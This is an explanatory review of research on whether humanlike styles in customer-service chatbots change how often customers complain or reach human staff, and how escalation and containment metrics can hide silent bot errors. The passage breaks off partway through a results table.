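# Does a humanlike style in customer-service bots reduce complaints and human review?

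## What counts as a humanlike style, and how does a problem reach a person?

Customer-service bots are programs that answer customers by text or voice, usually before any human worker does. Older ones return a scripted reply when the customer taps a menu option or types a phrase. Newer ones compose their replies with a large language model, and some can also do parts of the job without a person's help, such as looking up an order. Companies have long made these bots humanlike. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, list the usual features as a human name, a humanlike picture (an avatar) and the ability to converse as people do. They also note the underlying assumption that a humanlike bot does the job better.

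A humanlike style may also change what customers do when the bot makes a mistake. A customer who likes the bot might let the mistake pass, while one who expected more of it might demand a person sooner. Either reaction affects how much the company knows about its bot's errors, because complaints and requests for a person are two of the main ways it learns of them.

### The features of a humanlike style

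Anthropomorphism is the habit of seeing human qualities in things, and a humanlike style is the set of features in a bot's manner that encourage it. Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents*, sorted such features into verbal cues such as small talk, visual cues such as facial expressions, auditory cues, and invisible cues such as a pause before a reply. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, studied only wording, mostly from language-model systems. From 395 outputs that people had described as humanlike or harmful, they identified 19 types of expression that can make text seem human, including claims to have emotions, relationships and a personality.

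The working list for service bots is shorter. Several examples below come from *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2020). In 2018, the three researchers built a scripted bot that bought used clothes for a US retailer over Facebook Messenger.

- A name, often with an avatar. Schanke and colleagues drew human names at random from the 1990 census.
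- First-person speech, meaning "I" where a plainer bot would have "the system".
- Casual wording and small talk. The clothes were "previously loved" in the humanlike greeting and "previously used" in the plain one.
- Humour. The bot told one of four approved jokes just before it made its cash offer.
- Typing cues and delays. Customers saw read receipts and a typing indicator, and in some versions replies arrived at 70 words a minute instead of instantly.
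- A voice, sometimes with filler words and interjections.
- Expressed empathy, the words by which a bot acknowledges or mirrors a customer's feelings.

Small changes in style can affect how people judge a system, though not reliably. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 Americans, varied single features of a simulated language-model system. Adding speech to text made the system seem more human and led people to rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered ratings of risk, but in only one of the contexts. The experiment measured opinions about a system, and none of the participants had a complaint to make.

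The style a customer perceives can also differ from the one the designer intended. DeVrio and colleagues stress that anthropomorphism is a perception, so the same sentence may seem human to one reader and canned to another.

### Telling style apart from disclosure and capability

Identity disclosure means telling customers that they are talking to a machine. A bot can do this in any style. For example, DeVrio and colleagues collected a Meta AI output that opens with "Haha, I'm just an AI".

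Experiments often change a bot's style and whether it discloses that it is automated at the same time. The plain bot built by Schanke and colleagues introduced itself as "an automated service bot", while the humanlike one opened with "Hi I'm Teddy". In a follow-up test with 546 customers, the humanlike greeting, wording and typing cues raised the share of people who completed a sale by about five percentage points. This is observed behaviour, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the humanlike style and how much from dropping the word "automated".

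In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2024) tested the effects of disclosure and humanlike speech separately. A truck-sharing platform's voice bot phoned 11,000 drivers, and the researchers randomly varied whether it disclosed at the start of the call that it was a bot and whether it used interjections and filler words to sound human. Disclosure cut the probability of a response by around 11%. Humanlike speech raised it by over 5.6% and made conversations 24.9% longer, and it still improved results when combined with disclosure. It also raised drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%, though this is a weaker measure than responses and call lengths, which are observed behaviour. Because the platform was calling the drivers, the experiment has no bearing on how often an unhappy customer asks for a person.

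Capability, meaning what the bot can do, such as finding the order, applying the right policy and paying the money, is harder to hold constant. A company that replaces a scripted bot with a language-model one is likely to change style and capability at the same time, so a later fall in complaints could come from either. The two are hard to separate in controlled experiments too. Hu, Acikgoz and Yu, in *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, found that signs of autonomy made a bot seem more competent and raised satisfaction scores. Emotional cues made it seem warmer but did not raise satisfaction on practical errands. An experimenter who makes a bot more humanlike by having it show initiative therefore also changes how competent it seems.

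### One refund, followed to a person

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a language-model bot on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product, received a refund of 598, and wanted to know why it was 55 short. The bot replied, "I'm deeply sorry for the problem you have met." The customer sent a screenshot of the refund and got a standard message saying that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue with it. A human worker then took over, found a service fee that the original claim had left out, and refunded it.

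If the worker had not been there, the bot would in effect have refused money that the customer should get, but the case could still have reached a person in several ways.

A customer can ask for a person. Fin, a service bot from the software company Intercom, escalates by default when a customer clearly requests a human, and Microsoft's *Bot dashboard*, the guide to a reporting screen for its contact-centre software, lists user requests as a separate reason for a transfer. Asking for a person doesn't guarantee reaching one, though. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checkable programs, includes a sensible test of whether a reply escalates. The reply must provide a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or notice that a human will be in touch. An apology or a phone number for the customer to ring isn't enough.

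The bot can also hand the conversation to a person without being asked. In Microsoft's software, this happens when a rule calls for it or when the bot has failed too many times to match what the customer typed. Language-model bots can do this more flexibly. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes an agent that declares it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. This opens an escalation to a suitable person. The refund case might well trigger none of these handovers, because the bot had a standard answer ready and no sign that the exchange was failing.

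A separate monitoring program may catch problems the bot misses. Alibaba ran two. One tracked wording for signs of frustration, and the other checked for requests that had drifted outside the bot's permitted range. The first kind can miss customers who stay polite. When Wang and colleagues had a language model score the refund customer's negative feeling from 1 to 5, the score never went above 2, and it was 1 (neutral) in the round where the customer received the wrong answer. These scores came from the research, not the live monitor, but they show that a customer who is owed money can still sound calm.

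A supervisor can step in too. Each bot-led chat at Alibaba had a designated worker who could watch it and take over. Wang and colleagues classified 11,069 such chats:

| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| Monitoring program: request beyond the bot's abilities | 44.1% |
| Monitoring program: frustration or doubt | 8.6% |
| Supervisor's own decision | 12.3% |
| No escalation | 35.0% |

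These are observed transfers. The experiment compared supervised bots with human workers and did not vary the bot's style. The classification also has no separate category for customers who asked for a person, the behaviour a humanlike style is most likely to affect.

If the chat simply ends, the customer may come back. Wang and colleagues studied 680,676 chats and found that 43% were followed by further contact about the same issue within seven days. Human workers had handled the great majority of the chats, so a return visit on its own is weak evidence that a bot made a mistake.

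Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines a complaint broadly for the firms it regulates, as any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The Taobao customer's question, "Where is my money?", could arguably qualify if it were sent to a bank's bot, though it might not be recorded. Besides using any legal right to a human agent, a customer who gets nowhere with the company can go to an outside body. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned about bank chatbots that trap people in loops of unhelpful replies and, as Finextra reported, encouraged customers who could not get answers for lack of a human to submit a formal complaint.

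Some problems end without leaving a record. The customer may decide that 55 is not worth another half hour, or may shop elsewhere without complaining. Customers who believe the bot are the hardest to find, because someone who thinks the refund was correct has no reason to be unhappy and might even leave a good rating. DeVrio and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that humanlike technology often raises trust and that the trust can be misplaced.

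### What the measures count

| Term | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The passing of a conversation to a person, at the request of the customer, the bot, a monitoring program or a supervisor | A worker takes over the chat |
| Escalation rate | The share of bot conversations that pass to a person | Goes up with that takeover |
| Containment rate | The share of conversations that end without reaching a person, problem solved or not | Goes up if the customer gives up |
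| Repeat contact | A customer's return with the same problem within a set period, often seven days | The customer asks again two days later |
| Formal complaint | A grievance on record in a company's complaint process, or one sent to an ombudsman, regulator or court | The customer writes to the complaints department |
| Human review | Examination by a person of what the bot said or decided, whether or not the customer asked for it | An employee reads the transcript the following week |
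| Silent error | A bot error that leads to no escalation and no complaint | The customer accepts the wrong answer |
| Escalation sensitivity | Of all conversations containing an error, the share in which that error led to escalation | Requires a count of every wrong refusal, silent ones included |

Companies do not all define "escalation rate" the same way, so a published figure means little without its definition. Microsoft counts the percentage of bot conversations that the bot passes to a service representative or an outside phone number. Zendesk, another maker of service software, counts the percentage in which the customer asked to talk to a human. If a business rule makes the bot hand over the refund chat without the customer asking, only Microsoft's rate goes up. Only Zendesk's rises when a customer asks for a person and never gets one.

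The containment rate is the share of eligible conversations that end without a transfer to a person. In an example from the chatbot vendor Wonderchat, 560 of 800 conversations end this way, a rate of 70%. Wonderchat acknowledges that the rate doesn't measure whether the customer's problem was solved. Microsoft's deflection rate is nearly equivalent and includes conversations that the customer abandons midway.

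Human review and escalation can each happen without the other. A supervisor using Microsoft's software can review transcripts of chats that never left the bot. A worker who receives an escalated chat may fix the customer's problem without reviewing why the bot got it wrong. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined the handover features of three commercial systems, including Fin. They give the receiving worker the conversation history or an AI-written summary, but none tests whether the worker has understood it.

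### Why companies want fewer escalations, and why overseers may want some

The first reason companies try to limit escalation is cost. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, cite a 2020 industry estimate that chatbots save up to $0.70 per customer interaction. Each escalation reduces that saving because a person has to do the work. Compliance Week quoted Rohit Chopra, then director of the US consumer finance bureau, as saying that many financial institutions steer people toward chatbots "to reduce costs". The software firm Calabrio, citing Salesforce surveys, says the share of companies that report on case deflection (another name for containment) rose from 36% in 2018 to 67% in 2022.

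Chatbots can also benefit customers, mainly by saving them time. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a recent service episode. Between 77% and 79% of those who had used a chatbot reported waiting under a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who had dealt with a live agent. But chatbots had solved the problem in only 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. These are recollections, and people tend to take different problems to each channel, so the gap is not a precise measure of capability. It does explain why a customer seeking a refund might want to skip the bot, even if the bot is friendly.

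Some escalations are also unnecessary. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on simulated customers. With one persona, 31.2% of conversations that had an escalation route ended in a hand-off, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of the 179 hand-offs as wrong endings. In one case, 17 of the 20 models sent a manager a question that the policy required them to answer themselves. A customer's manner can evidently raise the escalation rate without any increase in real need.

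Zero hand-offs is still the wrong target. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a paper on predicting when an AI agent will fail, says a high hand-off rate is commonly mistaken for failure, when a timely hand-off can show that a system is working within its limits. *CHAP* treats the abstention rate as an operational signal because too many abstentions may point to missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base, unclear policies or badly set limits on what the agent may do alone. Escalation also helps those responsible for the bot's conduct, such as a quality team or a regulator, because a person can then see an error that the bot would otherwise repeat.

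Suppose a bot handles 1,000 chats in a week and gets 100 of them wrong, and 60 of those errors lead to escalation. Its escalation sensitivity is 60%. The company then makes the bot's manner warmer, and the next week, with the same traffic and number of errors, only 30 errors lead to escalation. If nothing else changes, the escalation rate falls by three percentage points and containment rises by three. The manager's dashboard shows an improvement, but 30 more customers have a wrong answer that no one at the company has seen.

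## Why might a humanlike bot make people complain less, or more?

The example of the 30 extra unseen errors depends on the assumption that a warmer manner makes customers escalate less. Researchers have proposed several reasons to expect this, and several to expect the reverse. The theories also differ on which measure should change. A customer might be too polite to tell a bot that it is useless but still complain angrily to an ombudsman, so requests for a person could fall without formal complaints falling too.

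Most of the evidence for these theories consists of ratings, choice of words and stated intentions. Hardly any of it counts escalations.

### Manners towards machines

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed a theory called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers have no feelings. One such rule is to soften criticism when speaking to the person it concerns. For example, most people will answer more kindly if a teacher asks how the lesson went than if someone else asks.

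In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then asked them how well the computer had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings than the other two groups. A second study, also with 30 people, got the same result with computers that spoke.

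Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original study's script. The computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and told them eight answers were right. It also praised its own teaching, so the polite reply was obvious. Heyselaar reports that in the original text-based study, participants rated the computer 5.6 on average when it asked for the rating itself and 4.5 when another computer asked.

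That computer had no name or face and called itself "this computer", never "I". The experiment therefore varied who was asking, not how humanlike the computer was. It measured ratings, and no participant had a grievance. The most direct implication for customer service is that a bot that ends a chat by asking "How did I do?" may get kinder scores than an independent survey would. People might also avoid asking for a person out of politeness, since that amounts to telling the bot it isn't good enough. Politeness gives them no obvious reason to hold back a formal complaint, which goes to somebody else.

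The original result may no longer hold, even for the kind of machine originally tested. Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment with 132 participants and found no politeness effect, with an average score of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once it becomes familiar, but acknowledges that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data. The original paper questionnaire might have helped to settle which explanation is right, but the replication left it out.

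*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues, in reply to Heyselaar, that the theory should apply to chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The argument from novelty weakens as chatbots become ordinary. Nobody appears to have rerun the 1999 design with a language model, which would be useful and inexpensive.

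The closest test is *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025), which measured how politely people write to a conversational AI system. It gave 1,684 people a series of text tasks with the system and varied only the system's picture: no icon, a robot or a human face. Politeness faded as people went on, recovered briefly at the start of a second task, and faded faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. It lasted longer when the system had a humanlike picture. This is some evidence, from observed behaviour, that style alone affects manners. It also suggests that the effect would be weakest late in a long, frustrating chat, when a customer is likely to be deciding whether to ask for a person.

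People seem even less polite in everyday use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 250,000 conversations and found that users were blunt towards the AI (giving terse commands with no softening) in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%. These figures suggest that politeness stops few customers who have lost money from complaining, although they don't compare styles of bot, and someone who leaves out "please" may still be reluctant to criticise.

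People may also be more polite when they think they are dealing with a human. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred more to a supposedly human interviewer than to a computer, and did more to engage or appease the interviewer. If customers behave the same way, telling them they are talking to a bot could weaken the effect of a humanlike style, even when the bot keeps its name and small talk.

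One result suggests that the customers with the most to complain about might soften their words the most. *The Rise of Robo-Reviews* (Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues, 2020) reports an online field experiment with 438 people in which asking for reviews through a chatbot made the reviews more favourable, especially when the product or service was objectively poor. Goeken and colleagues attribute this to social pressure, which they say grows with the gap between the customer's opinion and the one the requester would like to hear. The experiment changed how reviews were collected, not just the bot's style, and a customer who writes a kinder review may still complain. Still, a company that relied on its bot for feedback could get reviews that are most inflated where its service is worst.

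### Leniency towards a bot that makes mistakes

A lenient customer, unlike one who is merely polite, thinks less badly of the bot and would give it a decent rating even in private. A warm manner suggests good intentions, and people tend to forgive a mistake more easily when they believe the other party meant well.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat a bot that has just failed in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*. They recruited 244 people to label 20 pictures with a chatbot's help. The bot suggested the right label for the first 12 pictures and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologised, explained that it worked long hours in a dusty, badly cooled place, and promised to do better. Most of its lines were scripted, but GPT-4 wrote the greeting and the opening response to each message.

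All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the bot made the same errors in every version, so only its style varied. The bot was called either "Jamie", with a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a robot picture. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or kept to the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't.

Li and colleagues scored how much comfort people offered the bot in their messages, on a scale from 1 to 9. All three features (expressed emotion, the name and the emojis) increased it. The typical score was about 4.4 with all three and about 1.7 with none (converted from the logarithms in the paper). A score of 4 to 6 covers replies such as "That's okay, don't worry." One participant wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." These scores reflect observed behaviour. People's stated willingness to help the bot changed less, averaging 4.11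 out of 5 when the bot expressed emotion and 3.76 when it did not. The name and the emojis had no significant overall effect on willingness.

The experiment shows that people can be kind to a bot after watching it fail, but it is much weaker evidence that they would excuse a company whose bot failed. Nobody had lost money, and Li and colleagues did not measure blame, complaints or requests to speak to a person. The bot also talked about its own feelings, whereas expressed empathy in customer service is about the customer's feelings.

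Two details suggest that customers might report more errors. The questionnaire's example of help was correcting a wrong label, and a customer who corrects a bot tells the company about its mistake, if somebody reads the transcript. Sympathy for the bot could also turn into anger at whoever runs it. One participant who felt for the bot added, "I felt annoyance toward whoever was not cleaning the workspace." In the Taobao refund case, a customer might similarly forgive the bot but complain about Alibaba.

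A friendly manner may also fail to make up for a bot's mistakes. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reports this for physical robots and cites earlier work in which a robot's friendliness did not offset its faulty behaviour. This research measured people's perceptions of robots, so it applies only loosely to refund disputes.

### Feeling heard, or believing the answer

Some people who complain want acknowledgement as well as a remedy. If a bot recognises their frustration, they might be satisfied enough to drop the rest of their complaint. This is unlikely for the refund customer, who would still be missing the 55 however kind the reply. It is more likely for someone annoyed by a late delivery that has since arrived.

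Satisfaction scores offer some support for the idea that a humanlike bot could reduce complaints. *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) found in three experiments that when a chatbot expressed empathy, customers felt more strongly that someone was there and thought better of the information they received. Both effects raised satisfaction. Empathy could do harm when customers felt short of time.

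People may feel less heard when they know they are talking to a bot. In a study of 492 people, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written replies created more closeness than human-written ones, but only when they were labelled as human. A service bot that is labelled as a bot loses that advantage. The benefit of a personal tone may also be shrinking. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier experiment on conversational, human-sounding writing, still found that this style increased the sense of presence and, through it, improved attitudes to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than before, and there was no significant total effect on how warm or competent the bot seemed.

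Customers may also not complain because they believe the bot, though a friendly style doesn't reliably make people trust it in this way. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), people may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic.

### Disappointment, blame and intrusion

A humanlike bot might make people complain more because it raises their expectations. People judge a service partly against what they thought they would get, so the same poor answer is more annoying from a bot that seemed able to do better. Researchers call this expectancy violation. A bot called Teddy that chats easily may lead the refund customer to expect that it can look into the missing 55, whereas a plain menu would not.

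If a humanlike style causes complaints by raising customers' expectations, it does harm only when the bot fails, and a company could prevent some of that harm by promising less. Crolic and colleagues suggest that companies keep humanlike bots away from angry customers or, where that isn't practical, play down what the bots can do. If a modest introduction ("I can only help with simple questions") removed the extra complaints, that would be good evidence that expectations had caused them.

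A humanlike style can also lower expectations. Hu and colleagues found that signs of initiative raised a bot's perceived competence less when the bot was also emotional, and that this lowered satisfaction. A customer who finds an emotional bot less competent might ask for a person before the bot has failed. This is a prediction, because the study measured perceptions and satisfaction, not requests for a person.

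Customers may blame a humanlike bot as well as feel disappointed by it. We don't usually blame a vending machine for keeping our money, because we don't think it had a choice. But a bot that seems to have intentions may look as though it chose to refuse a refund. Li and colleagues' experiment provides evidence for the first part of this argument, that a humanlike style makes a bot seem to have intentions. People rated the bot on qualities such as intentions, free will and consciousness, giving it an average of 4.14 out of 7 when it expressed emotion and 2.70 when it did not.

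Participants did not clearly blame the bot more when it seemed to have a mind, since the same participants were more inclined to comfort it. But that bot had an excuse, and a service bot that cites policy to reject a valid claim has no similar one. Customers might then blame it more if it seems to have free will. If blame causes the complaints, lowering expectations beforehand shouldn't reduce them much, and the complaints should accuse the bot of lying or not caring.

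A bot that tells customers how upset they must be can provoke psychological reactance, the negative emotional response people have when they feel that something threatens their control or crosses their boundaries. The University of South Florida (2026) reported three experiments, one with a live language-model bot, in which messages that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions often provoked reactance. Dezhi Yin, one of the researchers, said that empathy from a chatbot "can feel intrusive and undermine trust".

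People who feel reactance usually try to regain control, which in a service chat they can easily do by demanding a human agent or closing the window. Because the sympathetic message itself triggers reactance, customers should react before they know whether the bot will solve their problem. A human name or a casual greeting should provoke much less reactance. Juquelier and colleagues and the South Florida researchers could both be right if the same sympathy comforts customers with time to spare but irritates those in a hurry.

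### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, for instance by buying from a competitor, or complain in the hope of getting an improvement. He called these responses exit and voice. Asking for a human agent and filing a formal complaint are both voice, so a company that counts only these won't notice the customers who leave.

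Suppose a shoe shop and a bookshop both give their bots a warmer manner, and complaints at each fall from 40 a month to 20. The shoe shop's customers feel better treated and keep buying, while the bookshop's customers find the sympathy grating, close the chat and buy elsewhere. You couldn't tell these cases apart from the complaint figures, but you could from purchase records, at least where people buy often enough for an absence to show.

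Purchase records don't show every problem. A customer who believes a wrong answer keeps buying, just like one who got the right answer. An unhappy customer may also stay because there is no real alternative, as with a local water monopoly. To identify these customers, the company has to check whether the bot's answers were correct and ask customers what they thought of them.

Loyalty makes complaint counts even harder to interpret. Hirschman argued that loyal customers put off leaving and are more likely to speak up, because they would rather see the company improve. If a humanlike bot makes people more attached to a company, complaints could rise while fewer customers leave. The people overseeing the bot would then learn more about its errors, but a manager with a target for reducing complaints would see the rise as a failure.

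### Telling the theories apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same chat. For example, the refund customer might like the bot's name but resent its sympathy. The average effect on escalation could then be close to zero even though individual customers react strongly. A good test would therefore record how many customers ask for a person, when they ask, and what they do afterwards. The predictions below compare a humanlike bot with a plain one that makes the same errors.

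| Mechanism | Prediction | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Social manners | Fewer requests for a person; higher ratings when the bot asks; formal complaints unchanged | The higher ratings disappear when an independent survey asks |
| Leniency | Fewer requests and complaints; higher ratings whoever asks | Customers know that the bot was wrong and excuse it |
| Feeling heard | Fewer requests and complaints; higher ratings | Customers still think the error serious but say they felt understood |
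| Trust in the answer | Fewer requests and complaints; higher ratings | Customers think the wrong answer is right, and complain once they learn otherwise |
| Disappointed expectations | More requests and complaints and lower ratings, but only after a failure | The effect shrinks when the company plays down the bot's abilities in advance |
| Blame | More requests and complaints and lower ratings, but only after a failure | Complaints accuse the bot of bad intent, even when expectations were low |
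| Reactance | More requests or abandoned chats; lower ratings | The reaction follows a sympathetic message, before the customer knows the outcome |

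## What happened to requests for a person when companies changed their bots?

A few companies have let researchers experiment on live customers. Two of these experiments, both at telecom companies, tracked how often customers needed or asked for human staff, but neither varied the bot's style alone. Others varied style but measured sales and phone responses. We have decent field evidence on why customers reach a human worker, but hardly any on whether a friendlier bot would change that.

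### Replacing phone menus with conversation

A large telecom company replaced its interactive voice response (IVR) system, the kind of phone system that tells callers to press 1 for billing and 2 for repairs, with a voice AI system that could recognise speech. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied Alibaba, used the company's data to study how the switch affected call length, demand for human service and complaints, all of which are observed behaviour.

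At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often, but both increases were temporary. Complaints fell and stayed lower.

For a while, requests for a person rose while complaints fell, which is a problem for anyone who uses one to estimate the other. One possible reason is that the new system made it easier to ask. Callers can tell a voice system that they want a person, but with a keypad they may have to sit through several menus to find the right button. Some of the extra requests could have come from callers who had always wanted a person and had less to complain about once they got one. This can't be the whole explanation, because complaints stayed down after the extra requests had gone. Perhaps the new system also gave better answers or sent people to the right department sooner.

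An earlier version of the research, the same team's 2020 working paper *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, reported a different result. It found no significant rise in demand for human service, even though the new system presumably made a transfer easier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) presented the same null result at a conference that December.

The two findings could both be right. Suppose 20% of callers ask for a person before the switch, 26% in the first month after it, and 20% in each of the next five months. The average for the six months after the switch is 21%, a rise of one percentage point, which is easy to miss. Changes to the data or the analysis between versions could also explain the difference. Either way, a company that compares only the averages before and after a change may miss a brief rise in requests for a person at the start.

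The conference version lists its method as difference-in-differences, which compares the change among callers who got the new system with the change over the same period among callers who did not. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a price rise, but not the effect of other changes that affected only one group.

For simple requests, complaints fell after the switch among both experienced and inexperienced callers. For complex requests, they fell as callers learned from their earlier calls with the AI system. This is some evidence that style alone doesn't explain the fall, since a more pleasant voice would probably have reduced complaints from the first call. Complaints also fell more among older callers, women and people who had used the old menus a lot. The heavy menu users may have had the worst experience to compare the AI system with.

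When the system misheard callers, both requests for a person and complaints went up. An overseer would want customers to react this way to a bot's mistakes, but speech-recognition failures are unusually easy to notice. A caller who asks about a bill and hears about broadband knows something has gone wrong, whereas a fluent reply can give the wrong refund amount without any such clue. The link is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because a bad line or a distressed caller could cause both the mishearing and the complaint.

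The new system could also take requests that the menu had no button for, so the study can't separate the effect of style from that of capability. To isolate style, the company would have had to run warm and plain versions of the same AI. The fall in complaints also doesn't show whether the system made fewer mistakes or callers reported fewer of them.

### Telling customers that staff stand behind the bot

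In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) worked with a multinational telecom company whose website bot introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". A program tried to match each customer message to a known purpose, such as cancelling a contract. If the program's confidence in a match was above 0.95, Lisa sent a prewritten reply. Otherwise, an employee approved Lisa's suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one. That reply then appeared in the same chat window.

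An employee's approval of Lisa's suggestion was both an escalation and a human review, and it happened before the customer saw anything.

For two weeks in February 2019, the company randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four versions of the chat. In one, the welcome message said a human colleague would read and answer any question that Lisa couldn't. In another, customers learned of the colleague only when an employee stepped in. A third version told them at both points. The last version never mentioned staff, and when an employee stepped in, customers saw only a notice that Lisa was looking for an answer.

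The experiment varied whether customers knew that people were involved. It did not vary humanlike style or identity disclosure, because Lisa kept the same name and identified itself as automated in every version.

| Average per chat | No mention of staff | Mention in welcome message | Mention when staff stepped in | Both mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's words per message | 7.12 | 8.75 | 7.21 | 8.90 |
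| Staff replies | 0.74 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Staff response time (minutes) | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Mentioning staff raised the observed number of staff replies by 38% to 70%, depending on the version. Gnewuch and colleagues estimated that the cost of human involvement rose by about the same percentage.

They attribute this to people writing differently when a person might be reading. A customer who expects only a machine to read the message types "wrong bill", while one who expects a person says hello, explains the problem and asks for help. Lisa's matching program was worse at handling the longer messages, so more of them went to staff.

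A second experiment supports the idea that customers were trying to make a good impression. The researchers gave 288 people an imaginary phone bill that was too high and had them ask a bot about it. No employees took part, though some participants believed they did. Participants who heard about staff wrote longer messages and scored between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 7 on a questionnaire about wanting to make a good impression, compared with 2.7 for those who did not. This fits the earlier finding that people make more effort with an interviewer they believe is human.

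The field results only partly fit this explanation. When customers learned about staff only at the moment an employee stepped in, their messages were barely longer than usual, yet staff replies rose almost as much as they did with the welcome message. The researchers' statistical model, which combines message length with two other features of the writing, shows a small change in how these customers wrote, less than half the size of the change with the welcome message. Something else must have added to the workload. Customers who had just found out that a person was helping may have stayed to ask more.

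Explicit requests for a person were rare. The researchers found none in 96.7% of the chats they read, yet employees had stepped in during 60.8%. Counting only requests would give an escalation rate of about 3%, while counting every chat in which an employee took part would give 61%. The confidence threshold caused most of the escalation. If the company had lowered it from 0.95 to 0.80, staff would probably have seen fewer chats, even with the same customers and problems.

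Customers were more likely to ask for an employee when the welcome message mentioned one. If a company's new bot is friendlier but says less about how to reach a person, requests could therefore fall even if the friendlier style has no effect. In a test of style, both versions of the bot need to give the same information about staff in the same place.

The extra work did not seem to help customers much. The researchers rated how fully each chat resolved the customer's problem, from 1 to 5, and found no significant difference between the four versions, possibly because employees had the same canned replies as the bot. Customers' language was slightly more negative when the welcome message mentioned staff, perhaps because people vent more when they think someone is listening. Even so, most participants in the online experiment said they would want to know about human involvement, and some said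 they would feel fooled if they found out later.

### Would a language model make the difference disappear?

Lisa could only match messages to a list. A bot built on a large language model handles full sentences far better and may even benefit from them, since "My bill is £12 higher than last month and I think my discount has ended" gives it more information than "wrong bill". So the part of the workload effect caused by Lisa's trouble with long messages has probably disappeared. Gnewuch and colleagues expected it to fade as the technology improved. They also suggested that language models might reduce the need for staff in some areas but increase it in others, because someone may have to check answers that are plausible but wrong.

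The effect on explicit requests for a person is more likely to last as the software improves, because it depends on what customers know and want, not on how accurately the software interprets their messages. Customers should also still want to make a good impression on a human reader, although this might no longer create work for staff.

Language models also change what triggers handovers to a person. Lisa brought in an employee whenever its confidence was too low, which accounted for most of the human involvement. A language-model bot can write a reply to almost anything, so a company that wants automatic handovers has to build them separately, as Alibaba did with its monitoring programs. Otherwise, it relies much more on customers to ask for a person. A change in style that made customers ask half as often could matter a great deal for a bot that never hands over on its own, but it would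 hardly have mattered for Lisa, because customers asked in only about 3% of chats.

### Trials that changed the bot's manner

The used-clothes trial by Schanke and colleagues is one of the few field experiments on style itself. They randomly varied the cash offer and how many of three humanlike features each customer's bot had: humour, delays, and "social presence", such as a human name and informal wording. Making the bot more humanlike increased completed sales.

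When the bot had all three features, the size of the offer also made more difference to whether customers accepted it, which was a drawback for the retailer. Schanke and colleagues argue that people who deal with a more humanlike bot start to judge whether an offer is fair, or to treat it as part of a negotiation. People may accept a machine's price as the output of a formula, but suspect a human buyer of trying to get a bargain.

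Customers who look harder at an offer might also look harder at a refund, so a humanlike style might make some silent underpayments easier to spot. The customer in the earlier Taobao example, who was 55 short, might check the sum more carefully with a bot called Teddy than with a form. This is speculative, because a low offer for old clothes isn't an error, and customers in this experiment could turn one down by leaving the chat, which in Hirschman's terms is exit rather than voice. The researchers also measured completed sales, not requests for a person.

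The truck-driver experiment in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* is a better test of style because it varied disclosure separately from style. The online appendix by Xu, Dai and Yan gives results for each of five versions of the call. The figures below are differences in percentage points from a plain-speaking bot that didn't disclose that it was a bot.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who said they might take the order |
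|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections, such as "well" | +5.6 | +10.1 |
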